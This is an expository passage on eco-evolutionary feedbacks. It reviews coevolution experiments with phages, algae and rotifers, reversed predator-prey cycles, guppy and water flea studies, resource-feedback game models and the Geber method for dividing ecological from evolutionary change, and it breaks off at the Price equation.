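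Time-shift tests showed a long arms race, in which the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. The populations in different tubes also diverged, and the bacteria ended up better at resisting phages from their own tube than phages from other tubes.

In 2011, Alex Hall and colleagues found that arms races between these two species slow down over time, while fluctuating selection continues and accounts for a growing share of the change in resistance and infectivity. They attributed this to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist, since each extra gain in resistance or infectivity reduced performance in other ways. A short experiment can therefore show an arms race that would not have lasted.

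The same year, Pedro Gómez and Buckling tested whether the two species also coevolve in soil that contains other microbes. They released marked bacteria and later recovered them for time-shift tests. The bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than phages from the past or future, which indicates fluctuating selection. Gómez and Buckling suggested that high resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness too much in soil for an arms race to continue.

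The three *Pseudomonas* studies show coevolution, but they focus on which bacteria resist which phages. They do not track how each change in resistance altered the sizes of the two populations, so they cannot show a full eco-evolutionary feedback.

Moving cultures into fresh medium also makes a feedback harder to detect. Frickel explains in a doctoral thesis that every transfer creates an artificial population crash and a sudden change in resources. If a researcher transfers 1% of a culture, the population must double between six and seven times to regain its old size, whatever the phages are doing. A chemostat avoids these transfers.

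### An alga and a virus, followed together

Frickel, Sieber and Becks (2016), in *Eco‐evolutionary dynamics in a coevolving host–virus system*, tracked population sizes and resistance together in chemostats containing a single-celled alga, *Chlorella variabilis*, and a virus that attacks it much as a phage attacks bacteria. An infected cell bursts after 6 to 8 hours and releases about 300 new infectious viruses.

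The experiment lasted 90 days, or about 100 algal generations. Three chemostats contained algae and virus, and three contained algae alone. All the algae descended from one clone, and the virus also started as a single genetic type. For the time-shift tests, the researchers took ten algal clones from each of 11 dates and exposed each clone to virus samples from all 11 dates, for a total of 1,210 combinations per chemostat.

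Without the virus, the algae stayed near the highest density that the chemostat could support. Algae grown with the virus crashed twice, recovered both times and stabilized after about day 45. The crashes and recoveries happened at almost the same times in all three replicates.

The time-shift tests explain this pattern. The algae crashed when none could resist the virus then present. Resistant algae arose and spread, and the population recovered. The virus then evolved to infect these algae too, which caused the next crash. Around day 45, a type of alga appeared that resisted every virus sample from its own chemostat, including those from later dates. As this type spread, the population stabilised. The virus survived because broad resistance slowed the algae's growth, which allowed some less resistant algae to persist.

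Here the researchers observed the whole loop, in which the virus changed the algae's numbers and selected for resistance, which then changed the numbers again. The evidence that evolution caused the recoveries is their timing and consistency. Yoshida's group had limited evolution in the rotifer experiments by starting with a single algal clone, but these algae also started from a single clone and still evolved through new mutations.

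Ten clones per date is also a small sample. A type that makes up a tenth of the population will be missing from such a sample about a third of the time, so the tests cannot show exactly when each type first appeared.

Frickel's thesis also estimates how much ecology (changes in the number of algae) and evolution (changes in resistance and infectivity) each affected the virus's growth rate. The two effects did not differ significantly, although this does not prove they were equal. Both were strongest early on, so an experiment that covers only the first few generations may exaggerate the long-term importance of evolution.

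The crashes left traces in the algae's genomes. Frickel, Feulner and colleagues (2018), in *Population size changes and selection drive patterns of parallel evolution*, sequenced ten clones from each chemostat on day 90. In the populations that had lived with the virus, about half of the common new mutations occurred in only one population, compared with 1% in the virus-free populations.

A likely reason is that each recovery began with a few resistant cells, whose descendants inherited whatever other mutations those cells carried. Population size therefore affected evolution across the genome, not just in the genes involved in resistance.

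Resistance evolved in much the same way in all three chemostats with the virus. Across ten dates, the pattern of resistance was on average 87% the same between chemostats, and the broadly resistant algae also resisted the viruses from the other chemostats. The *Pseudomonas* tubes had diverged much more. All three algal populations also duplicated the same stretch of DNA, about 77,000 bases long, and none of the virus-free populations did. The virus also kept adapting. *Strong selection and high mutation supply characterize experimental Chlorovirus evolution* reports plentiful mutations and strong signs of positive selection in six virus populations that coevolved with the alga.

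### Adding a third species

In another experiment in the thesis, Frickel and Becks added rotifers, which eat the algae. They ran three chemostats with algae and rotifers, three with algae and the virus, and three with all three species.

Without the virus, the rotifers and algae went through ordinary cycles with a quarter-cycle lag, and the algae showed no evolutionary change. When the virus was present, the rotifers died out after one cycle, around day 16, in every chemostat.

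The rotifers' brief presence still slowed the coevolution of algae and virus. Rotifers and virus together drove the algae below detectable levels, whereas the virus alone reduced them to a low of about 1,250 cells per millilitre. With so few algae, resistant mutants took longer to appear. The virus was scarcer too, so selection for resistance was weaker. Resistance therefore broadened later, and the algae took longer to recover. This is good evidence that a change in population size can alter later evolution, even after the species that caused it has gone.

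On day 57, when broadly resistant algae were common, the researchers added rotifers again. This time all three species coexisted until the end of the experiment, because the rotifers could eat algae that had evolved resistance to the virus. The comparison between the two introductions is imperfect, since resistance was not the only thing that had changed by day 57, but it shows an effect that researchers would miss if they studied each pair of species separately.

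With some viruses, it is harder to count the predators. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of temperate phages in periodic environments*, Goel, Beckett and Weitz (2025) study temperate phages, which do not always kill their hosts immediately. A temperate phage can insert its DNA into a bacterium's chromosome, and the bacterium then copies that DNA each time it divides. A count of free phages misses these copies, and a count of bacteria includes cells that a phage may later destroy. To link population size to evolution, researchers would need a separate count of the living cells that carry phage DNA.

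This work and Costa and colleagues' model are both theoretical, so they change what experimenters should measure more than they change the evidence. The interest in periodic environments also suggests another use for experiments with repeated transfers. Their regular supply of fresh medium makes it harder to study undisturbed dynamics, but it may reasonably imitate places where food arrives in pulses.

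### When predators peak before their prey

In 2014, Michael Cortez and Joshua Weitz used a model to show that coevolution can reverse the classic order of the peaks, so that predators peak a quarter of a cycle before their prey.

In a repeating cycle, every predator peak comes after one prey peak and before another, so researchers need a rule for deciding which species peaks first. *A predator-2 prey fast-slow dynamical system for rapid predator evolution* (2016) describes a rule under which predators peak first if their peak is closer to the next prey peak than to the previous one. In a 20-day reversed cycle, predators peak 15 days after one prey peak and 5 days before the next.

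The reversal can happen if three things are true:

- Selection favours extreme types over intermediate ones.
- Defence works well against predators that are poor at attacking.
- Being good at attacking is costly for predators.

Suppose prey are either defended or undefended, and predators are either weak or strong attackers. Weak attackers can hardly catch defended prey. Strong attackers can catch them, but they convert food into offspring less efficiently.

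When prey are scarce but undefended, weak attackers still eat well and multiply. The large number of predators then favours defended prey, which increase while predators are still common. The weak attackers then decline because they can catch little.

Strong attackers now have the advantage. The drawbacks of being strong keep them from becoming very numerous, but they can eat defended prey, so prey numbers fall even though predators are scarce. Defence no longer gives much protection, and undefended prey replace defended ones. Weak attackers can then catch their food without the drawbacks of being strong, so they take over again and the cycle restarts.

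Cortez and Weitz compared this theory with data other scientists had collected on three pairs of species: mink and muskrats, gyrfalcons and rock ptarmigan, and the cholera bacterium and its phages. According to Georgia Tech's *Evolution in Species May Reverse Predator-Prey Population Cycles*, those scientists had already noticed that the cycles were unusual, but no single theory explained them.

The data support the theory only in part. The model does predict a reversed order of peaks, but the bird and mammal records show only changes in population size, not the changes in attack and defence that should be causing them.

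The cholera data, from chemostat experiments that Yan Wei, Amy Kirby and Bruce Levin published in 2011, provide a closer test because the experimenters also checked whether the bacteria were resistant. In some cultures, phages kept bacteria scarce for hundreds of hours, which is unusual because resistant bacteria generally take over. For example, when the experimenters used only one of their phages, resistant mutants became dominant within 48 hours.

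Most of the cultures in which bacteria stayed scarce contained two kinds of phage. Some of the change among the phages was therefore one kind replacing the other rather than a phage evolving a new ability. Replacement could affect population sizes in the same way, but it is weaker evidence for coevolution. In one culture, bacteria resistant to both kinds became common, yet the total number of bacteria stayed low, and the experimenters could not explain why.

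Coevolution does not always reverse the order of the peaks, either. Cortez (2018) notes that the alga and virus in the 2016 experiment cycled out of phase. Van Velzen and Gaedke (2017), in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution*, show how the same model can produce either this pattern or the classic quarter-cycle lag, depending on how closely prey numbers and prey defence rise and fall together. Researchers therefore cannot identify coevolution from the order of the peaks alone.

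In *Reversed predator–prey cycles are driven by the amplitude of prey oscillations*, the same two researchers explain when to expect a reversal. They define the effective prey as

N_eff = N × (a/a₀) × (e/e₀)

Here N is the amount of prey, a is the predators' attack rate, and e is their efficiency at turning prey into offspring. The maximum values of a and e are a₀ and e₀. The effective prey is the amount of food the prey population actually provides to the predators.

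Suppose there are 100 units of well-defended prey. If predators attack them at 10% of the maximum rate and convert them as food at 60% of the maximum efficiency, the effective prey is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 units. If there are instead 50 units of poorly defended prey, attacked at 80% of the maximum rate and converted at 90% of the maximum efficiency, the effective prey is 36 units, so the predators have six times as much usable food even though there are half as many prey.

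In the model, predators always peak about a quarter of a cycle after the effective prey. For a full reversal, the effective prey must be highest when the actual prey are scarcest. If prey numbers vary tenfold over a cycle, changes in attack rate and efficiency must therefore change the value of each prey individual by more than tenfold in the opposite direction. A full reversal is much easier when prey numbers vary only a little.

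To test the idea, Van Velzen and Gaedke simulated 625 combinations of predator death rate and defence effectiveness for each of two ways defence could slow prey growth. Wherever the populations cycled, the predators' peak was closer to the next prey peak than to the previous one. The cycles came closest to a full reversal when predators died slowly and held the prey at low, fairly steady numbers. The cholera experiments fit this condition, since the phages kept the bacteria at 0.1% to 1% of the density they could otherwise have reached.

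Cortez and Weitz had missed the condition because they assumed evolution was much faster than ecology. In their fast–slow analysis, traits jump between extremes while population sizes barely change, so changes in the food supply always come mainly from trait changes. In van Velzen and Gaedke's model, traits changed more slowly than populations, which is closer to what DeLong and colleagues measured in real species. Their result makes reversed cycles more plausible in one respect, because the cycles do not require exceptionally fast evolution, but it also restricts them to systems where prey numbers stay fairly steady.

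Ordinary laboratory conditions may also explain why researchers have seen so few reversed cycles. The chemostat experiments with rotifers and algae used dilution rates of about 0.3 to 1 per day, which wash out 26% to 63% of the rotifers each day. These losses make it hard for rotifers to keep their prey at low, steady numbers. Van Velzen and Gaedke suggest running the same cultures at lower dilution rates to see whether the peaks reverse.

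## Feedback through a changed environment

In most of the loops described so far, organisms altered selection through their numbers, but they can also alter it by changing their surroundings. They deplete their food, release nutrients or change which other species can live nearby, and the new conditions favour different traits. Biologists call this process niche construction.

Feedback through population size alone acts at once. If half the fish in a pool die overnight, each survivor has half as many rivals the next morning. But a depleted food supply recovers gradually. If the shortfall shrinks by 5% a day, it takes about two weeks to halve, so selection depends on past as well as current fish numbers. Individuals that change the environment also share it with others that did nothing to change it.

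The two routes are hard to separate in the field because a denser population usually eats more, but an experimenter could separate them by putting the same number of animals in places with different histories.

### Guppies in artificial streams

Guppies in the mountain streams of Trinidad provide the most complete field evidence. Waterfalls keep most predators out of the upper reaches. Below the falls, where several species of fish eat guppies, the guppies mature younger and smaller and have more offspring. Above the falls they live at higher densities and mature later. Breeding experiments have shown that these differences are genetic.

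Bassar, Marshall and colleagues (2010), in *Local adaptation in Trinidadian guppies alters ecosystem processes*, tested whether the two types of guppy affect a stream differently. They built 16 channels, each 3 metres by half a metre, fed them with spring water and stocked them with stream invertebrates. Four channels had no fish. The others received either 12 or 24 guppies, all from high-predation or all from low-predation sites. The team ran the experiment twice, for 28 days each time, using guppies from a different river in each run.

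Channels with high-predation guppies ended up with more algae and fewer midge larvae, and fallen leaves decayed more slowly in them. Stomach contents suggest that diet explains these differences, since high-predation guppies had eaten more invertebrates while low-predation guppies had eaten more algae and debris. Wild guppies showed the same difference in diet. The effect on nutrients was less clear, because high-predation guppies excreted more ammonium only at the lower density, and the team measured the flow of nutrients through the channels in only one run.

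Changing the type of guppy had a larger effect than doubling the number of guppies on six of the 13 ecosystem measures, including leaf decay, and a smaller effect on the other seven, including the amount of algae. The results did not depend on which river the fish came from.

High-predation guppies also bred faster during the experiment. Channels that started with 12 of them ended with an average of 47, compared with 27 for the low-predation type. The total weight of fish was the same, so extra fish mass cannot explain the differences. The evidence on diet is weaker, because the earlier breeding experiments had established a genetic basis for age and size at maturity but not for diet.

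This is only half of the feedback loop, in which evolution changes ecology. The experiment was too short to show whether the altered channels would then select for different guppy traits.

### Effects that cancel

Guppies can affect algae directly, by eating them, or indirectly, by eating the invertebrates that graze on them or by adding nutrients to the water. Bassar, Ferriere and colleagues (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Ecosystem Effects of Evolutionary Adaptation in the Trinidadian Guppy*, separated these effects by putting electric fences around 4% of each channel. The fences kept guppies from grazing inside but let the same water flow through, so any difference in algae there between guppy types had to come from indirect effects.

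The direct effect of guppy type on algae was about three times as large as the total indirect effect and in the opposite direction. The indirect effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The team then fitted a model of how nitrogen moved through the water, algae, invertebrates, debris and fish in the channels. In the model, high-predation guppies had two large, opposing indirect effects on algae. They ate more invertebrates, which reduced grazing and increased the algae. But invertebrates also excrete nitrogen that algae need, so having fewer of them reduced the algae by almost the same amount. The total indirect effect was therefore less than 0.5% of the net effect.

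Guppies' direct and indirect effects on the amount of algae can cancel out and still influence selection on diet. Selection depends on how much the algae would change if guppies became slightly more or less herbivorous, and that change can be large even when the net effect is small. Bassar and colleagues assumed that scarce algae select against eating algae, and that diet can evolve independently of the guppies' other traits. Under these assumptions, including the indirect effects reversed the direction of selection predicted from the direct effect alone, for both types of guppy.

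That result is the best argument for tracing individual pathways, but it comes from the model. The fence experiment measured only the total indirect effect, and nobody observed selection on diet.

### Guppies moved to new streams

Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, studied the other half of the loop by moving guppies from high-predation sites into four natural streams that had no guppies and few predators. Earlier introductions had shown that such guppies evolve to mature later and at a larger size, but not why. The cause could be the lower risk of being eaten, or the crowding and food shortage that follow once the population grows.

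The two explanations predict different timing. If lower risk is the cause, selection should be strongest when the guppies arrive and weaken as they adapt. If crowding and food shortage are the cause, selection should be weak until the guppies are numerous enough to deplete the stream's food.

The team counted the fish every month, marking each one individually. Once a year they collected young guppies, bred them for two generations in the laboratory and compared the grandsons with males from the original population. Because both groups grew up in the same conditions, any consistent difference between them was probably inherited.

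Male guppies evolved to mature later and at a larger size, but only after a delay. The first two streams started with 0.14 and 0.22 guppies per square metre and showed no change until the third year. The other two started with 0.72 and 0.88, and both reached peak density and showed the change a year sooner. Across all four streams, males differed more from the original population when density had been higher the year before.

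A delay could also arise if the useful gene variants were rare at first and needed time to spread. In that case, heritable variation in male size should have risen as those variants became common. But in the one stream with a full family tree, it fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.26 over three years.

The guppies' environment had also changed by the time they evolved. Algae and invertebrates were scarcer than in guppy-free stretches upstream, and young guppies grew more slowly as density rose. This is good evidence that the guppies altered the selection on themselves. It does not separate the effect of food depletion from that of crowding itself, because the two increased together.

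Separate guppy experiments support each half of the loop. Reznick and colleagues argue that together these amount to a feedback, but they call the evidence that it continues circumstantial. To show that it continues, researchers would need to follow the introduced guppies as their diet evolves and measure whether the new diet changes the food supply enough to alter selection again.

### Water fleas revived from sediment

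Water fleas (*Daphnia*) produce resting eggs that sink into the mud and can survive for decades. Researchers can date the layers of mud, hatch the eggs and compare animals from different periods side by side.

Goitom, Kilsdonk and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid evolution leads to differential population dynamics and top‐down control*, used water flea eggs from a Belgian pond. The pond had no fish in 1970–1972, more than 250 kilograms of stocked fish per hectare in 1976–1979 and far fewer in 1988–1990. The team put 12 clones from one of these periods into each of 24 outdoor tanks, which held about 180 litres each. Half the tanks also held a caged stickleback, which the water fleas could avoid by staying near the walls or bottom. The experiment lasted 70 days.

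The team expected water fleas from before the stocking to control algae best in tanks without fish, and those from the years of heavy stocking to do best in tanks with fish. Without fish, the pre-stocking animals kept algae lower than animals from the latest period did, but not significantly lower than those from the heavily stocked years. With fish, average algal levels did not differ significantly among the three groups.

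Algae increased in many tanks between about days 40 and 55, when young water fleas were scarce. Goitom and colleagues suggest that adults outcompeted the young for food, leaving few to replace the adults that died. Fish predation had favoured smaller offspring, which may starve more easily. They inferred this from changes in the counts over time, so it remains a hypothesis.

This experiment shows evolution changing ecology. Fish stocking caused that evolution, but people controlled the stocking and the water fleas could not affect it. The team also did not test whether the algal blooms selected for different water fleas.

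A predator's arrival allowed a similar comparison in Lake Kegonsa, Wisconsin. The spiny water flea, which eats smaller *Daphnia*, became abundant there in 2009 and reduced the total weight of one *Daphnia* species by up to 60%. Einum, Ullern and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of population dynamics following invasion by a non‐native predator*, compared eight *Daphnia* clones from before the invasion with 11 from after it. They started 190 populations, each from a single newborn in 100 millilitres of water, and followed them for three months without predators.

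| Change after the invasion | Counting animals | Weighing animals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at low density | +23% | +15% |
| Carrying capacity | +27% | +23% |

Only the increase in carrying capacity measured by counting was clearly larger than chance would explain. An increase was surprising because the newer clones mature smaller and have fewer offspring, which should slow population growth. All the older clones had hatched from resting eggs, whereas most of the newer ones came from live animals, and this difference may have contributed.

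The experiment therefore shows that population growth had probably evolved, but it provides no evidence of how this affected the lake's algae or later selection.

### Selection inside pitcher plants

Bacteria, single-celled protozoa and mosquito larvae live in the rainwater that collects in pitcher plant leaves. The protozoa divide quickly enough to evolve within weeks. For 20 days, terHorst and Miller (2009) exposed replicate populations of one protozoan, *Colpoda*, to different combinations of direct and indirect effects from other species.

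Denim and Tweed's *In the depths of a pitcher plant* describes the published finding that a predator or a competitor alone caused selection on *Colpoda*, but the two together did not. The predator reduced competition, and the competitor drew away some of the predation. If researchers had studied only the complete community, they could have concluded that neither species mattered.

The experimenters created these conditions by choosing which species to add. The work therefore shows that a changed community alters selection, but not that the evolving *Colpoda* changed the community.

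*Rethinking niche evolution* followed four protozoan species in pitcher-plant leaves for several hundred generations. Weak competitors became stronger and strong ones became weaker. Each species seemed to respond to the whole set of competitors rather than to any one of them. This is closer to a feedback loop, because every species was part of the environment in which the others evolved. However, a change in competitive strength does not show which altered condition caused it.

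| System | Did evolution change ecology? | Did changed ecology alter selection? | Whole loop in one experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppies | Yes, in artificial streams | Yes, in natural streams | No |
| Belgian water fleas | Yes, in outdoor tanks | Not tested | No |
| Wisconsin water fleas | Probably, for population growth in the laboratory | Not tested | No |
| *Colpoda* in pitcher plants | Not tested | Yes, but experimenters made the change | No |

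None of these experiments demonstrates a complete feedback loop. Travis and Reznick (2013), in *What's A Meaningful Eco-Evo Interaction?*, would reserve the term "eco-evo interaction" for cases where an ecological state causes selection, which leads to a new ecological state and then to new selection. By that standard, they wrote, such interactions are "less widespread than claimed". Their remark carries extra weight because both worked on the guppy experiments. The stick insects mentioned earlier remain a rare reported case of a complete loop in the wild, one that involves the birds that eat them.

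### Small effects in a variable world

Sceptics can accept all these results and still argue that weather, season and migration matter far more than evolution outside a tank, and the guppy studies give them some support. Rainy-season floods washed food out of the introduction streams, and the guppies stopped breeding. In the artificial streams, nine of the 13 measures differed significantly between the two runs, which used fish from different rivers. El Sabaawi (2015) points out that light also limits some processes that guppy type affects, such as the growth of algae. In a shaded stream, a change in guppies may therefore do little to increase that growth.

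The experiments provide the least evidence about migration, because their designs excluded it. Barriers kept other guppies out of the introduction streams, and the water fleas lived in closed tanks. In an open population, immigrants could undo local evolution before it changed the environment.

In *Local adaptation in Trinidadian guppies alters stream ecosystem structure at landscape scales*, Simon, Bassar and colleagues (2017) compared eight natural streams. Streams with locally adapted guppies had less algae and more invertebrates, as expected from the artificial channels. This pattern was visible even though five of the seven physical and chemical conditions they measured varied more than tenfold among the streams. But eight streams are a small sample, and the comparison cannot rule out every other difference between them as the cause.

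Another reply is that a small net effect can result from large effects that oppose each other, as the guppy model and the *Colpoda* experiment suggest. As with cryptic cycles, a small net effect does not prove that interactions are weak, but this is a poor reason to assume large opposing effects whenever a study finds nothing. Researchers can test for masking by blocking one pathway. For example, they could hold invertebrate numbers constant and check whether guppy type then has a larger effect on algae.

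When two effects cancel, masking matters little for predicting how much algae a stream will contain, but the separate pathways may be decisive for predicting how the guppies will evolve. In *The Newest Synthesis*, Schoener (2011) considered it still unknown how important evolution's effects on ecology are across systems. Statistical methods for separating the causes of change in wild populations give partial answers, but they do not show how a closed feedback loop would behave over time.

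### Games that change their own payoffs

Models of cooperation show this feedback. For example, individuals may share a resource that cooperators restore or use sparingly, while defectors take as much as they can. The resource's condition then determines which strategy is more successful.

In 2016 Joshua Weitz and colleagues modelled this situation in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. Write x for the share of cooperators and n for the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). Rearranged slightly, their equations are

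dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x, n)

dn/dt = ηn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here g is how much better cooperators do than defectors, and η is again the speed of the environment, now relative to that of the strategies. The parameter θ is how quickly cooperators restore the resource compared with how quickly defectors degrade it. The resource improves when the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ), which is one third if θ is 2.

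The advantage g comes from pairwise encounters. Two cooperators each receive R and two defectors each receive P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives S and the defector T. These payoffs have one set of values when the resource is exhausted (subscript 0) and another when it is full (subscript 1), and the model blends the two in proportion to n:

g(x, n) = (1 − n)[(R₀ − T₀)x + (S₀ − P₀)(1 − x)] − n[(T₁ − R₁)x + (P₁ − S₁)(1 − x)]

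In the case that produces oscillations, all four bracketed differences are positive. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors when the resource is exhausted and worse when it is full.

When the resource is full and most individuals cooperate, defectors do better, so they spread and the resource declines. Once it is low enough, cooperators do better. They spread and restore the resource, which gives defectors the advantage again.

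Whether this settles down depends on the rewards for leading a change compared with those for following one. When the resource is exhausted, S₀ − P₀ is the gain from cooperating while almost everyone defects, and R₀ − T₀ is the gain from cooperating once almost everyone else does. When it is full, T₁ − R₁ and P₁ − S₁ are the corresponding gains from defecting early and late. The oscillations grow if

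(R₀ − T₀)(P₁ − S₁) > (S₀ − P₀)(T₁ − R₁)

The oscillations grow when followers' gains outweigh leaders' gains. Each change of strategy then starts slowly and speeds up, so it overshoots. If leaders' gains are larger, the oscillations die away. If the gains are equal, the system repeats whatever cycle it started on.

Suppose R₀ − T₀ is 2 and the other three differences are 1. The left side is then 2 and the right side is 1, so the oscillations grow. With each cycle, the population gets closer to being all cooperators or all defectors, and the resource gets closer to being full or exhausted. Eventually, each cycle takes twice as long as the one before. In Costa and colleagues' predator–prey model, by contrast, each pair of invasions is shorter than the last, and the cycles end.

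### When the environment's speed matters

In Weitz and colleagues' model, η affects how long the oscillations take but not whether they grow, because the resource never settles at an intermediate level by itself. If the share of cooperators stays above the threshold, the resource improves until it is full, and if the share stays below, the resource declines until it is exhausted.

Many real resources settle over time, as a fish stock under constant fishing usually approaches an intermediate level. Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay studied such environments, and others with tipping points, in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020). They found that the outcome depends on the rewards for leading and following and on how fast the environment changes relative to the strategies.

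A simple version replaces the equation for the resource with

dn/dt = η(x − n)

The resource now moves towards a level equal to the current share of cooperators. With the same payoffs as before, the system has an equilibrium at which about 62% of individuals cooperate and the resource is 62% full. This equilibrium is stable if η is above about 0.09. Below that, the system cycles indefinitely.

An environment that responds quickly corrects a change in strategy before it has gone far. If defectors become slightly too common, the resource drops at once and defection is no longer advantageous. When the environment responds slowly, defection remains advantageous long after defectors have become too common, and there are far too many of them by the time the resource has fallen. Heyde and Mahadevan's model behaves similarly when its environment is slow.

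As in the general stability theory described earlier, a strategy mix that is unstable in a fixed environment can be stable if the environment responds quickly enough. But if leaders' gains outweigh followers' gains, the equilibrium in this version is stable at every speed, so a slow environment alone is not enough to cause cycles.

### Chance and networks

These equations treat the population as infinitely large, which matters most when the oscillations grow. In a population of 1,000, a share below one in a thousand is less than one individual. Sooner or later chance eliminates the rare strategy, which stops the endless oscillation that the equations predict. The resource then runs down and stays exhausted if the cooperators have died out, or stays full if the defectors have.

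Mutation or migration can prevent this by reintroducing the missing strategy. The turns then stop getting longer, because neither strategy stays below a certain share. With an advantage of 1 per unit of time, a strategy needs about 7 units to rise from one in a thousand to half the population, and about 14 to rise from one in a million. Rare migrants can therefore help determine the length of the cycle, along with payoffs and resources.

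Chance can also sustain cycles where the equations predict a steady state. In 2005, Alan McKane and Timothy Newman showed that random births and deaths can keep restarting predator-prey oscillations that would otherwise die away. The same can happen in a game with a shared resource if its oscillations fade slowly. Repeated cycles alone therefore do not show that the equilibrium is unstable.

Network structure can remove the conflict that drives the oscillation. The equations assume that any two individuals are equally likely to meet. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues studied populations in which each individual interacts with k fixed neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up a payoff c to provide a benefit b. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and neighbours compete to fill each vacancy, selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k. Cooperators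 do well because their neighbours are often cooperators too.

Suppose that when the resource is full, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other individual's by 5. In a well-mixed population, defectors spread and the resource declines. If everyone has four neighbours, cooperators can spread even when the resource is full, so a full resource no longer leads to its own decline. With six neighbours, defection is favoured again and the oscillation can return. This calculation assumes that everyone draws on one shared resource.

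If each place has its own resource, different places can be at different stages of the cycle. Yu-Hui Lin and Joshua Weitz found in 2019 that cooperators can then advance in waves across depleted areas, with defectors following into the places the cooperators have restored. The average over a large area may hardly change while every part of it booms and collapses.

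## Measuring how much of a change is ecological and how much evolutionary

Suppose that a population of birds on an island is growing more slowly than it did ten years ago, and that its food supply and the average size of the birds' beaks have both changed since then. Either change could explain the slowdown, or both could. In a chemostat, a researcher can remove the prey's genetic variation and see what happens, as in the single-clone rotifer experiments, but nobody can do this with the island's birds.

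Hairston, Ellner and colleagues (2005), in *Rapid evolution and the convergence of ecological and evolutionary time*, proposed a way to divide a change into ecological and evolutionary parts. Biologists often call it the Geber method, after Monica Geber, who helped to devise it. The paper also gave a new definition of rapid evolution, as genetic change that measurably affects ecological change happening at the same time. Earlier researchers had judged an evolutionary rate by comparing it with other evolutionary rates.

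### Sensitivity times speed

Let X be an ecological quantity, such as a per-capita growth rate, that depends on an average trait z and an environmental condition k. If both change smoothly, the chain rule of calculus gives

dX/dt = (∂X/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂X/∂k)(dk/dt)

The product containing z is evolution's contribution, provided that the trait change is genetic, and the product containing k is ecology's. Each product multiplies the growth rate's sensitivity to a variable by the speed at which that variable changes. If each extra millimetre of beak depth raises the growth rate by 0.1 per year, and beaks deepen by 0.2 millimetres a year, evolution adds 0.02 to the growth rate each year. A slowly changing trait can therefore contribute more than a rapidly changing environment if the growth rate is sensitive enough to the trait.

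The same arithmetic can be applied to changes that don't involve evolution. *Temporal resolution of birth rate analysis in zooplankton* applies it to birth rates, separating the effect of food, which acts through fecundity, from that of predators, which acts through the proportion of adults. Some measures of how strongly species interact use only the sensitivity, so they don't show how much a factor contributed to a change. For example, a population may be extremely sensitive to temperature, yet temperature contributes nothing in a year when it stays the same.

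### A worked example with two dates

Field biologists rarely have smooth curves. More often they have a "before" and an "after", and they need to know the growth rate for every combination of old and new trait with old and new environment:

| Growth rate | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Old trait** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **New trait** | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The population went from 0.50 to 0.45. The other two figures describe populations that never existed, so researchers have to estimate them from a fitted model or create the combinations in an experiment.

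One route from 0.50 to 0.45 changes the trait first. The growth rate falls by 0.20, to 0.30, and then rises by 0.15 when the environment changes. The other route changes the environment first, which raises the growth rate by 0.10, to 0.60, and the new trait then lowers it by 0.15. Evolution's effect is −0.20 by one route and −0.15 by the other. Since neither order is more correct, the method averages them. Write X₂₁ for the growth rate with the new trait in the old environment, X₁₂ for the reverse, and X₁₁ and X₂₂ for the observed start and end:

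Evolution = ½[(X₂₁ − X₁₁) + (X₂₂ − X₁₂)] = ½(−0.20 − 0.15) = −0.175

Ecology = ½[(X₁₂ − X₁₁) + (X₂₂ − X₂₁)] = ½(0.10 + 0.15) = +0.125

The two effects add up to −0.05, the observed change, but the evolutionary effect was three and a half times that size and the ecological effect, in the opposite direction, was two and a half times that size. Govaert (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics*, reports a similar real case, in which evolution and ecology made roughly equal and opposite contributions to a plankton community's response to the herbicide diuron.

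The order of the two changes matters because the trait's effect depends on the environment. The new trait lowers growth by 0.20 in the old environment but by 0.15 in the new one, and the difference of 0.05 is the interaction between trait and environment. Averaging the two orders assigns half of this interaction to ecology and half to evolution.

Researchers usually report the size of one contribution relative to the other, here 1.4 to 1. Dividing evolution's contribution by the total change gives 3.5 (−0.175 / −0.05), but it would be misleading to say that evolution caused 350% of the decline.

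### Finches, copepods and rotifers

Hairston and colleagues first tried the method on a predator–prey model by Peter Abrams and Hiroyuki Matsuda. In that model, prey evolution affected the predators' growth rate 63% as much as changes in prey numbers did. Evolution's share of the two effects' combined size was therefore about 39% (0.63/1.63).

Hairston and colleagues then turned to the medium ground finch. Grant and Grant's *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* describes how the bird's body size and two beak traits changed several times on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major between 1972 and 2001. Hairston and colleagues treated body size and beak shape as the evolving traits, and seed density and the fraction of large seeds as the environment. They found that evolution contributed 2.2 times as much as ecology to changes in population growth.

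They describe this as evolution being more rapid than ecology. Evolution was more rapid in their sense of the word, even though DeLong and colleagues found that finch beaks changed more slowly than the number of finches did.

Their other field case was a freshwater copepod, a small crustacean that switches each year to producing dormant eggs. The date of the switch evolves in response to fish predation. The effect of this evolution on the number of dormant eggs per animal was about a quarter of the direct effect of changes in fish predation.

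In 2012, Lutz Becks and colleagues found that in chemostats with rotifers and clumping algae, changes in the algae's clump size, which is their defence, affected rotifer growth over 90 days more than changes in the amount of algae did (reported in Govaert 2022, *Quantifying eco-evolutionary contributions to trait divergence*). This is the most controlled of these estimates. Govaert's 2018 guide treats clump size in that study as perfectly heritable, which may slightly overstate its heritability, given the lag between genes and clump size mentioned earlier.

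The same assumption is much less safe for the finches and copepods. The 2005 method counts every change in the average trait as evolution, whether it comes from genes, plasticity or a change in the population's age structure. In one population of red squirrels, for example, plasticity accounted for 62% of a shift in birth dates. *Does rapid evolution matter?* (Ellner, Geber and Hairston, 2011) acknowledges that their earlier method can seriously over- or underestimate evolution's effect when much of the trait change is not heritable.

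### The Price equation

Their solution builds on an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides a change in an average trait between parents and offspring into two terms:

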